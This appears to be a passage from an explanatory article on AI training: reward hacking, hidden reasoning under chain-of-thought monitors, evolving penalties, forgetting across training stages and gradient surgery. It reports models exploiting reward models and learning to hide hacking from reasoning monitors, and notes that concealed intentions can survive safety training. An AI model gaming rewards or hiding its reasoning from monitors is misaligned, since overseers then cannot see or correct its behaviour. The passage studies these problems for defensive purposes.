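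A constraint might cause less hiding than a permanent penalty because its pressure stops once the model reaches the limit. But while the model is over the limit, the multiplier keeps rising, which strengthens the incentive to hide.

### Keeping a monitor out of training

One remedy is to measure what the model does instead of how it describes its actions. Google detected the increase in hacking because it also checked the solutions for signs of it. A constraint on those signs would be harder to satisfy by not mentioning the hacking, although a model might still find shortcuts that the check misses.

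Another remedy is to keep some measures out of training. According to a passage of Google's report that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company avoids training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning, or using their output as a training signal, so that the reasoning stays informative. This is sensible, but a score kept out of training can't enforce a constraint during training. A developer can still use it to check a finished model, as HC-RLHF does with held-out prompts, and decide what to do if the model fails.

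Training against a reasoning monitor doesn't always backfire. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper on monitoring the "chain of thought" a model writes before answering, found that light optimisation could produce more capable and better-aligned agents. *predicting when rl training breaks chain of thought* describes the earlier evidence as inconsistent, since reasoning became less informative in some studies but not in others. Google's small run is therefore evidence that hiding can happen, but not that it always will.

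Training against a model's chain of thought (CoT) is also an easy mistake to repeat. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses several such incidents and warns that later models could partly inherit the hidden thinking if developers start training them on reasoning from the affected models.

### Penalties that change during training

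A developer can also look for new exploits while training is still under way. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, do this with a method called Dynalize. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers, together with their reward scores and a label showing which ones that score would reinforce. It looks for habits that the reward model seems to favour and can add one penalty to a list. A smaller model checks every new answer against the list, and the training reward becomes

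$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5\, n_t(x,y)$$

where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score and $n_t$ is the number of penalties that the answer triggers at step $t$. If no sampled answer in a step triggers a penalty, the program removes it from the list.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on each of two tasks, replying to patients as a counsellor and writing short stories. When they trained it on the reward model alone, about 60% of the counselling replies started with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". Probably no one would have written a constraint against either pattern beforehand.

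They measured quality with separate benchmarks. The final scores here are averages over steps 150 to 200:

| | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Stories, best | Stories, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| With changing penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while quality fell. Adding penalties raised peak quality and made the later decline much smaller. The same language model, GLM 5.2, wrote the penalties and graded the counselling benchmark, which could have favoured the new method. But grading with Kimi K3 gave a similar final gap, 4.05 to 3.59.

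The researchers also tried to repair the reward model. They supplemented the original 30,000 comparisons with about 15,000 that targeted the habits they had found, then retrained the reward model and started again. The language model exploited the new reward model too, mostly in different ways. This supports looking for exploits throughout training instead of trying to remove them all beforehand.

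Dynalize helps with unmeasured behaviours because nobody has to name the behaviour in advance. But it can find a habit only after the model has started to show it, and it is better at finding common habits than rare ones. Each check uses 32 answers, two from each of 16 prompts, and a new penalty needs evidence from at least two prompts. If a habit appeared independently in 1% of answers, about 4% of checks would find enough evidence, and the chance of finding it at least once in a run's 40 checks would be about 80%. That chance would fall to about 2% for a habit that appeared in one answer in 1,000, and some harmful answers are at least that rare.

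The list also needs upkeep, even though a language model writes it. The counselling run produced 20 penalties. Penalties for rare habits came off the list once those habits disappeared, but the most common habits persisted at low rates, so the list tended to grow. Checking every answer against the list takes extra computation.

Removing an unused penalty is risky because a later reward could bring the corrected behaviour back, and training would not penalise it until the language model found it again. A developer could keep such penalties permanently, but Dynalize would still be a weighted sum. Each penalty subtracts half a point, so a new reward worth more than that could outweigh it. Giving each discovered behaviour its own threshold and multiplier would address this, but Baldo and colleagues didn't test that version. They also used only one task at a time, and they expect exploits to be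 harder to detect when a model trains on several.

### What later training can undo

Developers often train a model in stages, with different prompts and rewards in each, so a constraint from one stage may be missing from the next.

In *CARE-RL*, Zhang, Wu and Lu (2026) measured how much a model loses between training stages. They trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, first to follow instructions, then to chat, then to solve mathematics problems. Each stage used only its own reward.

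| After training on | Instruction following | Chat | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 28.7 | 37.9 | 53.5 |
| Instructions | 38.6 | 36.8 | 52.7 |
| Chat | 36.9 | 43.4 | 48.1 |
| Mathematics | 36.7 | 42.1 | 62.3 |

The first stage raised the instruction-following score by 9.9 points, and the next two stages reversed 1.9 points of that gain, about a fifth. Chat training also lowered the mathematics score well below its starting level before the last stage raised it again. These losses came from rewards that had no obvious conflict with the earlier skills. The 1.9-point loss is small, though, and comes from a single training run.

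Zhang and colleagues reduce the loss by protecting what earlier stages changed. After each stage, their program records the main directions in which the model's parameters moved. In later stages, it splits each update into parts. If a part would reverse an earlier change, the program cuts it to 20% of its size. It increases by 20% any part that would continue an earlier change, and leaves the rest alone. With this method and a better reward model for chat, the final score for following instructions was 38.1, and the average over all benchmarks rose from 48.3 to 50.7.

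Removing every part of an update that lay along the earlier directions reduced forgetting, but the model's overall average was only 48.7. The method also can't distinguish wanted changes from unwanted ones. If an earlier stage taught the model an exploit along with a skill, the method could protect both.

*Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (Ding, Xiong and Yang, 2026) reports a larger loss in a related model trained on programming, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order. The mathematics score rose from 59.63 to 66.49 during the mathematics stage, fell to 59.90 after question answering, and ended at 57.66, slightly below where it started. The programming score changed much less.

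A short return to mathematics training then raised the score to 66.04, with limited changes to the other skills. Ding and colleagues also recovered some of the loss without training, by reversing selected later parameter changes. With a budget of 9.8%, this restored 57.4% of the accuracy lost to question answering. Such repairs take little computation, but the developer has to notice the loss first.

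### Removing conflicts from each update

Instead of repairing the damage afterwards, a developer can train on all the objectives together and remove conflicts from each update. Gradient surgery does this by comparing gradients, which here are the changes to the parameters that would most improve each objective. If the gradients $g_{\text{old}}$ and $g_{\text{new}}$ point in partly opposite directions, their dot product is negative, and the program removes the opposing part:

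$$g'_{\text{new}} = g_{\text{new}} - \frac{g_{\text{new}}\cdot g_{\text{old}}}{\|g_{\text{old}}\|^2}\; g_{\text{old}}$$

When two gradients conflict, gradient surgery removes from each the component that opposes the other, then adds the results. In a model with two parameters, suppose $g_{\text{old}} = (1, 0)$ and $g_{\text{new}} = (-1, 2)$. Their plain sum is $(0, 2)$, which makes no progress on the old objective. After surgery, the gradients are $(0.8, 0.4)$ and $(0, 2)$, and their sum is $(0.8, 2.4)$, which improves both objectives.

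In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) apply gradient surgery separately to each module of the network, because agreement in one module can otherwise hide a conflict in another. If the dot product of two tasks' gradients is −3 in one module and +3 in another, the total is zero, and surgery on the whole model would change nothing. Ding and colleagues similarly found that the whole-model gradients for mathematics and question answering were almost unrelated throughout joint training, even though individual modules showed consistent conflicts.

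Modular surgery raised the average score by 4.3 points on a Llama model and 4.5 on a Qwen model, compared with ordinary training on mixed tasks. The gain was smaller in Zhang and colleagues' tests, at 1.7 points on Qwen2.5-7B and 1.5 on Qwen3-4B.

Surgery requires prompts and rewards for the old objective in every batch, so training continues on that objective. Unlike a constraint, it does not set a level that the old behaviour must maintain. The two methods could be combined, but these experiments did not try that.

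### Does safety fade in the same way?

The experiments on training stages and gradient surgery measured skills, not safety, so they don't show whether harmlessness would hold up better or worse than mathematics. It might hold up worse because a later reward, such as one for user approval, may conflict with it directly, whereas training on creative writing doesn't reward mathematical errors.

The OpenAI study by Jagadeesh and colleagues is more directly relevant to safety. After fine-tuning on deliberately harmful examples, their trait-trained model kept more of its good behaviour than a model without reinforcement learning, but it still lost some. Those examples made the test harsher than most later training.

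Keeping a safety objective in later training probably helps, as it did when Lou and colleagues kept a harmlessness term while training for helpfulness. But keeping old objectives may not be enough. When Ding and colleagues trained on all four of their skills together, mathematics performance still ended lower than after training on mathematics alone.

A constraint is harder to maintain when someone else does the later training. A company that fine-tunes another developer's model may not have the original scorers, prompts or thresholds. Even if it has them, it may want behaviour that the original developer limited.

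If safety fades, a short return to safety training might restore it, just as a short return to mathematics training restored mathematical ability for Ding and colleagues. This may work less well if the later stage has taught the model to exploit its rewards. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that serious misbehaviour learned this way, including hiding intentions, can survive safety training.
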